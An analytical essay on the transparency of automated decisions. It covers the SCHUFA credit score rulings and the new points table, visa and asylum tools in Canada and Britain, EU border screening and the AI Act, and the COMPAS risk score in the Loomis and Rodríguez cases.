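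The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, but it did not object to publishing formulas. The toy lender could send its rule with the applicant's figures and a sentence on what would have led to approval. This would be short enough for the applicant to understand and would include everything needed to check the decision.

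Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. If they think an explanation would reveal one, they must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A judge who sees the secret material can also check whether the explanation matches it. But the procedure is slow, and few people will go through it over a €10 phone contract.

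### SCHUFA in the German courts

German courts have since applied these rulings to SCHUFA's old scores. In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden considered the case of a person who had a score of 85.96% and was refused a loan. PPC Land reports that the court found SCHUFA had violated the right of access by not explaining the particular factors and weights behind the score.

Four other people sued SCHUFA in the civil courts. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the company had already sent them their stored data and the scores it had passed to businesses in the previous twelve months. For each score, SCHUFA gave the estimated chance that the person would meet their obligations and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had got from the ratings to the estimated chance.

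They had good reason to ask, because ratings such as "high risk" don't show how much each factor counted. As with the toy lender's refusal letter, an applicant can't tell whether improving one factor would be enough for approval.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the four cases on 21 October 2026. It set aside the rulings against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, so SCHUFA formally won all four appeals. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes written reasons that are much less favourable to it. If a score decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and it cannot refuse by making a general claim of business secrecy. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and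 the claimants must rewrite two requests that the Federal Court found too vague.

This goes further than US law, which lets a lender name its reasons without giving their weights, but it applies less often. A US lender must give reasons for a refusal whether a computer or a loan officer made it, whereas a German applicant is entitled to an explanation only if the score was decisive.

Applicants rarely know whether a higher score would have got the same application approved, because the bank or shop that refused them holds the evidence. The Federal Court of Justice recognised part of this problem and, Rijo reports, named six appeal courts that had demanded too much of consumers. A lender could often answer the question in one sentence.

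The court also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", the figure consumers saw when they looked up their own credit. SCHUFA calculated it from its scores for different industries, with 40% of the weight on the bank score. It never passed the base score to companies, so the figure played no part in any lender's decision.

In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the October judgments as outdated just because SCHUFA is already replacing its old model. The warning is sound, because companies can go on using the old scores until the end of 2028 and other credit bureaus haven't necessarily published theirs.

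### The new right to a human review

Borrowers have had another route since 20 November 2026, when the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. Member states had to write it into national law a year earlier, as the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) notes.

Article 18(8) applies when a lender uses automated processing of personal data in assessing a consumer's creditworthiness. The consumer can ask for a person at the lender to intervene. They can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

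The right applies whether or not the computer decided alone, so the consumer doesn't have to argue about whether the score was decisive. The consumer also exercises it against the lender, which knows its own cut-off and can change the outcome. For instance, an applicant can tell the lender about a newly signed permanent job contract that the score left out. However, the directive covers credit agreements, so it wouldn't have helped the Austrian customer who wanted a phone contract. A lender that buys its scores can also explain them only as far as the bureau allows.

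Germany's implementing law added section 37a, a rule on credit scoring, to the Federal Data Protection Act. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the consumer federation vzbv calls it the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, with more specific requirements for transparency and for the data that scores may use. The federation still wants to know whether section 37a reliably covers every score that a company buys from an outside provider.

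### A credit score that people can add up

SCHUFA introduced its new score on 17 March 2026. Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the old method used about 250 pieces of data and the new one uses 12 criteria. The new score is an interpretable model because each criterion earns a published number of points, which add up to a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score, and consumers now see the same number as companies that use it.

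The table below combines SCHUFA's explanations with the full list in Jäger's *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026). The last two columns show an invented case. A 26-year-old has lived with their parents for ten years and has had a bank account with an overdraft for four. They have never borrowed money or missed a payment. They then move to another city for a job, open a second bank account, and buy on account from two new online shops, which both check their credit. The "after" column shows their score three months after the move.

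| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 (just settled) | 264 (none) | 264 | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 0 (under 3 months) | 69 (20 years) | 23 | 23 |
| Oldest credit card | 0 (under 6 months) | 81 (15 years) | 24 | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0 (under 7 months) | 94 (20 years) | 63 | 0 |
| Newest flexible credit line | 0 (under a year) | 36 (none, or over 2 years) | 36 | 36 |
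| Enquiries and contracts for accounts and cards, past year | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) | 117 | 82 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) | 99 | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0 (three or more) | 66 (none) | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining instalment loan | 0 (over 6 years) | 61 (none, or up to 3 years) | 61 | 61 |
| Instalment loan status | 0 (open or badly settled) | 19 (repaid) | 9 | 9 |
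| Property loan | 0 (none) | 55 (current loan or guarantee) | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | 0 (no) | 38 (yes) | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | **100** | **999** | **800** | **674** |

In Expatica's guide for foreigners in Germany, a score of 800 is in the top class, "outstanding", which starts at 776. A score of 674 is only "acceptable", two classes lower. The person has lost 126 points without paying anything late, and can see that 63 were for the move, 35 for the account and 28 for the shops.

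They can also work out what to do next. Once the new account is more than a year old, they will get back 35 points, enough on its own to bring them to 709, the lowest "good" score. They should probably not apply for a credit card in the meantime. They would lose the 24 points they get for having no card, because a new card earns nothing for six months, and they would lose another 38 because the application would count as a second enquiry. Their score would drop to 612, in the lowest class. Even after a year, the card would earn 23 points, one fewer than having no card. Expatica suggests entry-level credit cards as a way to build a score, which may work in the long run, but the table shows that a new card would lower this applicant's score at first.

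A US-style list of reasons would be much less useful to this person. If a lender cited the four criteria on which they fall furthest below the maximum, it would list the time at their address (94 points short), the credit card (57), the property loan (55) and the age of their bank contract (46). All four reasons are true, but the applicant could do little about any of them within a year. The list would omit the account enquiry, which ranks fifth but will lift them into the next class by itself.

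Outsiders can also examine the rule. SCHUFA gives 100 points for a newly settled default, 135 after a year and 152 after two. It deletes the entry after three years, and a person with no default gets 264. A person's score therefore rises by 112 points when the entry is deleted, although their behaviour hasn't changed. Under the published rule, people also seem to lose 55 points when they pay off a mortgage, because only a current loan counts. Anyone can now ask SCHUFA whether its data support these jumps, which nobody could have done in such detail with the old model.

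SCHUFA's change would also be good evidence that a readable model can replace a complicated one, if the new score predicts defaults about as well as the old one. Huertas reports that SCHUFA says it does and that its customers' tests confirmed this, but gives no figures.

### Why people still could not explain their scores

Consumer advice centres nevertheless heard from people baffled by the new score. The vzbv report analyses cases from March to May 2026. Some people's ratings had dropped when the new score was introduced, although their finances and payment habits hadn't changed. One complained that consumers couldn't see which factors had caused the change or how to improve the score. Others had asked SCHUFA and received only general information.

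The report can't show how common this is, because advisers picked out especially striking cases. According to SCHUFA's own figures, which Huertas cites, 83% of consumers stay in the same class, 9% move up and 8% move down. If those shares apply to all 68 million people in its files, about 5.4 million move down.

Much of the confusion arose because the published table explains a score, but these people wanted to know why their scores changed when the model did. Explaining that would take both models, and SCHUFA never published the old one in this form. The 26-year-old's loss of 126 points is easy to explain because the same table produced both totals. SCHUFA tells people that the old base score and the new score can't be compared, which is a fair technical warning but doesn't help someone who was "outstanding" one day and "acceptable" the next.

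Other complaints were about justification. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored only 695. The table explains why, since savings and income aren't among the twelve criteria. He objected that a measure of creditworthiness ought to include them. Another consumer asked what their home had to do with their finances. SCHUFA replies in general terms that people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. It doesn't publish the figures that would show whether a move justifies deducting up to 94 points, or whether people who move for a better job are as risky as those who move because they can't pay the rent.

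Young people have a similar complaint, because several criteria favour longer histories. A 22-year-old told advisers that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as risks. Age isn't a criterion, but a 22-year-old can hardly have held a credit card for 15 years. According to Jäger, SCHUFA answers that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in the "good" or "outstanding" classes. Young people can therefore score well, but the figure doesn't show whether the remaining third are more likely to default.

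A readable score also does not correct wrong data. One person disputed the date SCHUFA held for their address and was told to supply an official certificate, which they would have to pay for. They could look up how many points they lost because of the mistake, but could not get it fixed for free.

The most serious limit is that the published score may not be the one the lender used. Only about a quarter of the companies that bought SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to it by March 2026, according to Huertas. Christine Steffen, a consumer adviser whom Jäger quotes, objects that people can't tell which score a company is using. An applicant might see 800 in SCHUFA's app and be refused by a bank that used an old score. The table would then fully explain a score that the bank hadn't used. Banks also apply their own tests of income and spending, and SCHUFA's table doesn't contain any bank's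 cut-off.

So the applicant still needs a letter from the lender, even when the bureau's model is completely open. For the 26-year-old, a good letter might say that the bank used the new SCHUFA score, that the score was 674 and the bank requires 709, and that the application passed every other test. It would list the points for each criterion and the data behind them, so the applicant could spot an error. It would also say that the score will reach 709 when the account enquiry lapses, if nothing else changes, and name an employee who can review the decision. The bank already has all this information, and it would fit on one page.

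## Immigration and border control: officers' reasons and secret screening

In immigration, software often sorts or summarises an application before an officer decides it and writes the reasons. A lender that relies on a credit score has to account for that score, but a refusal letter can be clear and true without telling the applicant what the software did. At the border, states also withhold the criteria they use to screen travellers, because anyone who knew the criteria could evade them.

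### Sorting visa applications in Canada

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used statistical models since 2018 to sort applications for visitor visas. It started with applications from China and India and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes how the system works:

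1. It looks for simple applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.
2. It finds these applicants eligible without an officer's assessment.
3. An officer checks them for security risks and criminal records, then makes the final decision.
4. The system sorts the other applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess them in full.
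5. Officers also review a sample of the automatic approvals to check that the system is working as intended.

Officers can process simple applications 87% faster at the eligibility stage this way. The system can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

The rules IRCC uses to assess applications seem to be readable. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in February 2026, says the department generates "if-then" rules with AI models and has used them to assess more than 7 million applications. Experts vet the rules before use. IRCC considers systems that keep learning on their own generally unsuitable for such decisions, because their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce.

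Applicants can't read the rules, however, so a model that IRCC's staff can follow is still a black box to them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared IRCC's published impact assessment of the system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The assessment emphasised transparency and safeguards, while applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that they swapped theories about minimum bank balances and whether owning property helps. People with puzzling refusals are probably more likely to post on Reddit, so the study can't show how common this confusion is. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them, and that the records they can obtain don't clearly show whether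 the system played any part in the decision.

### How automatic approval can affect refusals

IRCC's main reassurance is that its tools only approve people. That doesn't guarantee equal treatment for the rest. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants who are all eligible, and officers wrongly refuse 20% of the eligible people they assess:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 60 | 20 |
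| Assessed by an officer | 40 | 80 |
| Approved by an officer | 32 | 64 |
| Total approved | 92 | 84 |
| Wrongly refused | 8 | 16 |

Twice as many people were refused in group B as in the other group, even though the software refused nobody and the officers treated both groups alike. Each person refused would get a letter with an officer's reasons, but none of the letters would reveal the difference between the groups.

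Nobody has shown that Canada's system has this effect, and New Canadian Media found no independent review that had looked for it. The outlet reports that 34% of French-speaking African applicants got study permits in 2023, compared with 38% of English-speaking ones. But according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, officers alone wrote the rules for sorting study permits, so the gap is poor evidence about rules produced by machine learning.

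IRCC could investigate this with its existing sample. If officers refuse many of the people the system would have approved, not being approved automatically puts applicants at a disadvantage, and IRCC should check which nationalities are least often approved automatically.

### Chinook and the duty to give reasons

Much of the controversy in Canada concerns another tool, Chinook, which displays the contents of an application in a spreadsheet. IRCC says that Chinook doesn't use AI or recommend decisions. In *Mehrara v Canada*, the Federal Court (2024) said that one part of Chinook sorts an applicant's details into columns, and another provides ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt. Officers can also keep temporary notes and see "risk indicators", warnings about trends that IRCC has detected.

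Some of these warnings may start with the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which searches past applications for patterns linked to fraud and other problems. IRCC says the tool's results don't go directly to the officers who decide applications. Risk specialists first choose whether to investigate, and the deciding officer receives any findings.

Whatever tools an officer uses, the decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible, the standard the Supreme Court of Canada set in *Vavilov* in 2019. A court reviewing a refusal starts with the officer's reasons and asks whether they are logical and deal with the important evidence. An officer can meet this duty of justification without describing the software.

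Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a degree in chemical engineering, wanted to study management in Canada. The pandemic had halted her production business, and she explained in detail how the course would help her run a new one. The officer refused her application because he or she saw no logical progression in her plans and doubted that she would go home, partly because her child would travel with her. The court set the refusal aside because the officer hadn't explained what was wrong with the study plan, or why Mehrara had less reason to return even though her husband was staying in Iran.

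Mehrara won without showing what Chinook had done, and the court rejected her arguments about the tool itself. She claimed that, because of Chinook, the officer probably hadn't read everything. Canadian courts presume that officers consider all the evidence, and the judge saw no reason to drop this presumption when officers use Chinook. Her file had no risk indicator, and the officer testified that she didn't know what the indicators were. But the judge criticised IRCC for deleting all the material Chinook generates every day. He warned that other cases might need it, especially those with risk indicators.

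### What reasons can hide

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) shows the same pattern in other challenges. Applicants lost *Haghshenas* and *Raja* in 2023 after objecting to Chinook without evidence that it had caused an error. Applicants won *Safarian* and *Khosravi* the same year because the officers' reasons were illogical or ignored their study plans. Government lawyers also can't repair such reasons later. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) reports that in *Bista*, a 2026 case, the court rejected their attempt to fill the gaps in an officer's reasoning.

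This approach works well when the reasons are bad, but it does much less for an applicant whose refusal letter is well written. Suppose an officer sees a warning on a file, looks harder than usual for problems, and finds that the applicant's savings are slightly low. The letter cites the savings, which is a true and relevant reason. The same officer might have approved an unflagged applicant with the same savings, but the letter wouldn't reveal this. To find out, a court would need to compare similar files with and without warnings.

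Applicants can't make that comparison themselves. Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that they must prove how a tool affected their case, but often can't get the information they need. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that a 2025 ruling, *Pjetracaj*, may even be a step towards requiring "clear evidence".

Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She also thinks a high-risk flag makes officers look for grounds to refuse. This is a lawyer's impression, not a measured effect, but it would be a form of the overreliance that researchers have found among doctors.

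Applicants now get fuller reasons for refusals. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) says the department has sent officers' notes with most temporary resident refusals since July 2025 and with most permanent residence refusals since May 2026, though it sometimes removes sensitive parts. The notes make it easier to spot an argument that ignores the evidence. Adding a short line stating how the software classified the application, and whether the officer saw a warning, would help reveal the hidden part of the process.

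### Invented duties and a missing judgment

Sometimes the reasons given for a decision reveal an earlier error. In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a scientist who studies the immunology of ageing. Powell (2026), in *When AI gets it wrong*, reports that the refusal letter described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done this work or claimed to. In a disclaimer in the letter, IRCC disclosed that it had used generative AI and said that an officer had verified the content. IRCC reopened the case after her lawyer objected.

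The minister's briefing note from the same month states that IRCC doesn't allow generative AI in support of decisions on applications, but it also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses. An officer who decides an application from such a summary is relying on the AI's output, whether or not the department counts that as support for a decision.

Adé could see the mistake because the letter repeated it. If the summary had left out one of her jobs, the error would have been harder to detect, since the letter might have said only that she had too little experience.

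A Federal Court ruling of November 2026 shows that a court can catch a serious error without knowing what caused it. A refugee tribunal had taken away a man's refugee status, quoting a nonexistent Federal Court judgment on whether criminal harassment is a serious crime. The judge found it "completely unclear" how the quotation arose and sent the case back (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*). The man's lawyer doesn't think AI was involved, and the tribunal tells its members not to use it.

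### British tools for visas and enforcement

From 2015, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officers gave red applications more scrutiny. An official inspection in 2017 found that officers approved nearly all the green applications but only about half of the red ones. The gap doesn't prove that the ratings caused refusals, because the tool was supposed to put weaker applications in the red group.

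The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results. If officers refuse more people from a country because the tool rates them red, and the tool then counts those refusals as evidence of risk, it will keep rating people from that country red. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a judge ruled on the case.

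Another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends people for immigration enforcement. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 showed that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted it. This gives busy officials a reason to accept doubtful recommendations, so a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the tool is accurate. The Home Office could require an explanation in both cases, or mix in some recommendations it knows to be wrong and check how often officials reject them.

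### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has also introduced language models into asylum cases. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers one tool that summarises interview transcripts and another that searches for and summarises information about conditions in different countries. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the digital rights charity Open Rights Group, reports that both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Home Office rolled out the search tool in July 2025 and the interview summary tool in April 2026.

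In pilots between May and December 2024, the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to the immigration law service EIN. Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the caseworkers who used the rest, 23% weren't fully confident in them, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

If the same error rate applied to 1,000 new cases, 90 summaries would be faulty. The harm would depend on whether anyone still checked the summaries before caseworkers used them, and whether caseworkers also read the transcript. In April 2026 the minister told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). But the more carefully they read it, the less time a summary can save. The Home Office should measure how long caseworkers spend on the transcript with and without a summary,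 and how often they notice when facts have been deliberately left out of a test summary.

The error rate could also be much higher than average for some people. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the errors were spread across nationalities, languages, and simple and complex cases. An interview may be harder to summarise when it is conducted through an interpreter and events are told out of order.

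The Home Office doesn't share the AI tools' output with asylum seekers, or even tell them that it will use AI, according to a legal opinion reported by EIN. The applicant is best placed to notice a mistake in the summary but never sees it. If someone describes two arrests and the summary mentions only one, a refusal that calls the danger to them "an isolated incident" might read well and still be wrong. The Home Office could send the summary to the applicant's lawyer before the decision and allow a few days for corrections. This would take some of the time the tool saves, but national security and trade secrets would be weak objections to showing people a summary of their own words.

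### Fixed criteria for air passengers

Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, listing details such as the route, the method of payment and the luggage. Under a 2016 EU directive, they send these records to national units that look for terrorists and serious criminals. The units compare the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", combinations of facts that they associate with a crime such as drug smuggling. In June 2022 the CJEU upheld the directive in case C-817/19, but interpreted it narrowly.

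The court held that criteria aren't "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It gave two further reasons for excluding such systems. An officer must review each match individually before the authorities act on it, but would have little to review if no one could understand why the system had produced the match. Passengers might also lose their right to an effective remedy in court, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, because they couldn't show that a match was discriminatory.

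Individual review matters because most matches are wrong. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the matches for at least five of every six people the automated systems had flagged.

Under the ruling, the authorities don't have to reveal the criteria to a passenger during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger does go to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the program. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

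The scope of the AI exclusion is less clear. The wording covers systems that change themselves, but the argument about opacity applies equally to a neural network that doesn't change after training. Canada's method for visas, in which a model proposes if-then rules and people vet them before use, seems to avoid both self-modification and opacity.

### ETIAS, iBorderCtrl and Quiet Skies

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is for visitors who don't need a visa, such as Americans and Britons. The EU scheduled its launch for the last quarter of 2026. Travellers apply online, and the system compares their answers with security databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If it finds no match, it issues the authorisation automatically. Otherwise staff check the match, and if it is genuine, officials in one member state decide the application.

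The screening rules rely on statistics about matters such as overstaying and refusals at the border. Staff use these statistics to define risk indicators that combine facts such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The law forbids indicators that reveal characteristics such as race or religion, but a nationality combined with a city of residence could still single out an ethnic group.

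Officials can't refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator, and must assess the person individually. A refused traveller receives a ground from a fixed list, such as a risk of illegal immigration, and can appeal in the country that refused them. Many screening systems offer less than this, but, as with a Canadian refusal letter, the traveller still doesn't learn which indicator led officials to look at the application.

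iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project that ended in 2019. Its computer-generated border guard questioned volunteers and analysed their faces for signs of lying. In an early test on 32 people, the underlying technology was right about three-quarters of the time. Suppose 100 of 100,000 travellers lie and the tool is right about 75% of both liars and honest people. It would flag 75 liars and 24,975 honest travellers, so about 0.3% of its accusations would be correct.

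In March 2019 Patrick Breyer, a German politician who joined the European Parliament later that year, sued for access to the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. In December 2021 the EU's General Court told the agency that funded the project to reconsider part of its refusal, but allowed it to withhold much of the material to protect the developers' commercial interests. The CJEU dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. This secrecy, kept for commercial rather than security reasons, made it harder for the public to examine a lie detector before any country decided to use one.

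In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration ran a programme called Quiet Skies, which used secret rules to select air passengers for extra screening. Air marshals watched some of them during flights. The agency didn't tell passengers that they had been selected or why. In 2018 the *Boston Globe* reported that marshals had monitored about 5,000 US citizens over several months and found none of them suspicious. Two years later, an official inspector found that the agency hadn't developed the measures it needed to show whether the programme worked.

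The government ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. It said the programme cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack. It also accused the previous administration of misusing the programme politically, so its assessment wasn't neutral. The inspector's finding that the agency couldn't demonstrate a benefit is stronger evidence against the programme.

### The AI Act's duties to explain

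The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the authority that uses an AI system and the person the system affects. Article 13 requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to provide instructions and make the systems transparent enough for the authority to interpret their output, but it gives travellers nothing directly. Under Article 86, which Górski quotes, a person can ask the authority to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Sovrano and colleagues see this explanation as a way for people to exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision.

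Both articles cover many uses in policing and migration. The high-risk list includes lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, and tools that help officials examine asylum or visa applications. A duty to explain the system's role would supply much of what Canadian and British refusal letters leave out, though the Act doesn't apply to those countries' own decisions.

The exceptions are broad. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU or national laws restrict it, so a state can legislate to keep an explanation secret, or where another EU law already provides the right, as the GDPR does for some automated decisions. The Act excludes systems used only for national security, and requires policing and migration systems to be registered in a non-public section of its database. It generally doesn't treat a program as AI if people wrote all its rules, so a simple screening rule could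 affect thousands of travellers without triggering either article.

The timetable is also slow. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone those for policing and migration, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 arguably took effect on the original date because it is in a different chapter. But an authority could argue that nobody can use it yet, because it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter. Any AI components of the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027.

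### Judges and cleared auditors

The security case for secrecy is strongest when a criterion describes something people can easily change. If smugglers learn that officers look for tickets bought with cash the day before a flight, they will book earlier and pay by card. Secrecy protects much less when the criterion is age or nationality, which a traveller can't change, although a gang could still recruit different people. A gang can also learn secret criteria by sending several travellers and seeing whom officers stop. Adding random checks makes this harder, because the gang can't tell which stops were random.

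None of this is a reason to hide the criteria from a judge. Britain and Canada already use special advocates in some security cases. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue for the person, but usually can't discuss it with them afterwards. They can expose a weak case, but being unable to ask the person about the evidence is a serious drawback. If a passenger paid cash because their bank card had been stolen, the advocate won't know to say so. The passenger therefore needs at least the gist of the suspicion, such as "the way you booked your journey".

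Security clearance also doesn't help a judge understand a black box. A judge can read a secret list of criteria and assess whether each is lawful, but can do little with the millions of parameters in a neural network. A state that limits who may check its system therefore has more reason to choose one that those people can understand.

Judges see only the cases that people bring, and few travellers will sue over an hour's questioning. Auditors with security clearance could examine the whole system. The AI Act allows a similar check, in which security-cleared officials from the supervising authority can inspect the technical documents of policing and migration systems on the agency's premises. An auditor should also test the system, for instance by changing only the nationality in thousands of records and seeing which matches change.

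The auditor should then check whether the criteria work by comparing the travellers they select with travellers chosen at random. Suppose a rule picks out 600 travellers and officers find grounds for concern about 100 of them. If officers gave the same scrutiny to 600 random travellers and found grounds for concern about 2, the rule would be 50 times better than chance. If they found grounds for concern about 90, the rule would be barely better than chance, and most of the 100 findings would reflect how closely officers had looked. An agency could publish both totals without revealing the criteria.

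## Criminal justice: scores that defendants cannot inspect

A risk score can help send someone to prison or keep them there. Criminal courts let defendants question witnesses and examine most of the evidence against them, so defendants have a stronger claim to see how a score works than borrowers or patients do. Yet some of the scoring software that American courts and prisons use is a trade secret.

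### COMPAS in use

Prison and probation departments first used COMPAS to decide how to supervise and treat offenders. Staff complete the questionnaire from the person's criminal file and an interview. CloudNine describes 137 questions on subjects that include criminal history, work, social life, drug use and beliefs. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley explains in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that the report rates the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of 1 to 10. A separate part lists needs such as housing or addiction treatment. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and Michigan's also uses it, according to the State Appellate Defender Office's *How Personal Data and Algorithms Send People to Prison*.

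The company behind COMPAS, now called equivant, doesn't disclose how it weighs the answers. A defendant may see the answers and the final score, but the New Mexico Legislature's *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2020) points out that without a licence they can't see how the score depends on the answers.

### Question 19

In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler attributes the refusal to a high COMPAS score.

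Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the answers. According to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), New York's version of COMPAS counts prison misconduct twice, through the official disciplinary record and through question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The answer to question 19 is a matter of opinion, and the one given for Rodríguez didn't fit his clean record. Prison staff admitted the mistake, but he had to return to the board in 2017 with the same score.

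He could show that the answer was wrong, but not how much it had changed his score. The board could reasonably have ignored an error that added one point out of ten, but an error that moved him from low risk to high would have removed the main reason for the first refusal. The board released him in 2017 despite the score, so he never learned the size of the error, which he could have worked out in a minute from a published points table.

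Such mistakes may be common. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, about 73% of forms with 130 answers (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would contain at least one. But this overstates the problem if many answers don't affect the risk score. The company said in 2018 that the score has only six inputs and that most of the questions assess needs. If each input is a single answer, about 6% of scores would include a mistake. If the six inputs combine 30 answers, about 26% would. Outsiders can't tell which of these figures is closest without the formula.

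### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report containing the scores warned that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

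Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, for three reasons:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and the secrecy of COMPAS prevented him from checking its accuracy.
- He had a right to an individual sentence, whereas the score described how people like him tend to behave.
- COMPAS took his sex into account.

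Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, said that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The same person could be among the riskiest in one group and close to average in another.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Loomis in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the accuracy of the listed answers against his own history. It held that his sentence was sufficiently individualized because the score was only one consideration. It also held that using sex made the predictions more accurate.

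The court did set limits. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) quotes them: judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the score can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

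1. the company keeps its method secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors
2. the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
3. some studies have questioned whether COMPAS overrates the risk of minority offenders
4. the company compares people with a national sample, and nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin
5. the tool needs regular monitoring and adjustment as populations change

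### The trouble with the ruling

Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect defendants' right to due process. Rodríguez's case shows a weakness in the court's reasoning about accuracy. He checked the answers, as the court said Loomis could, and found an error, but he couldn't show that it had changed his score.

The warnings are also hard to act on. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders doesn't know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 4. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* expressed doubt that warnings would change how judges weigh the scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers.

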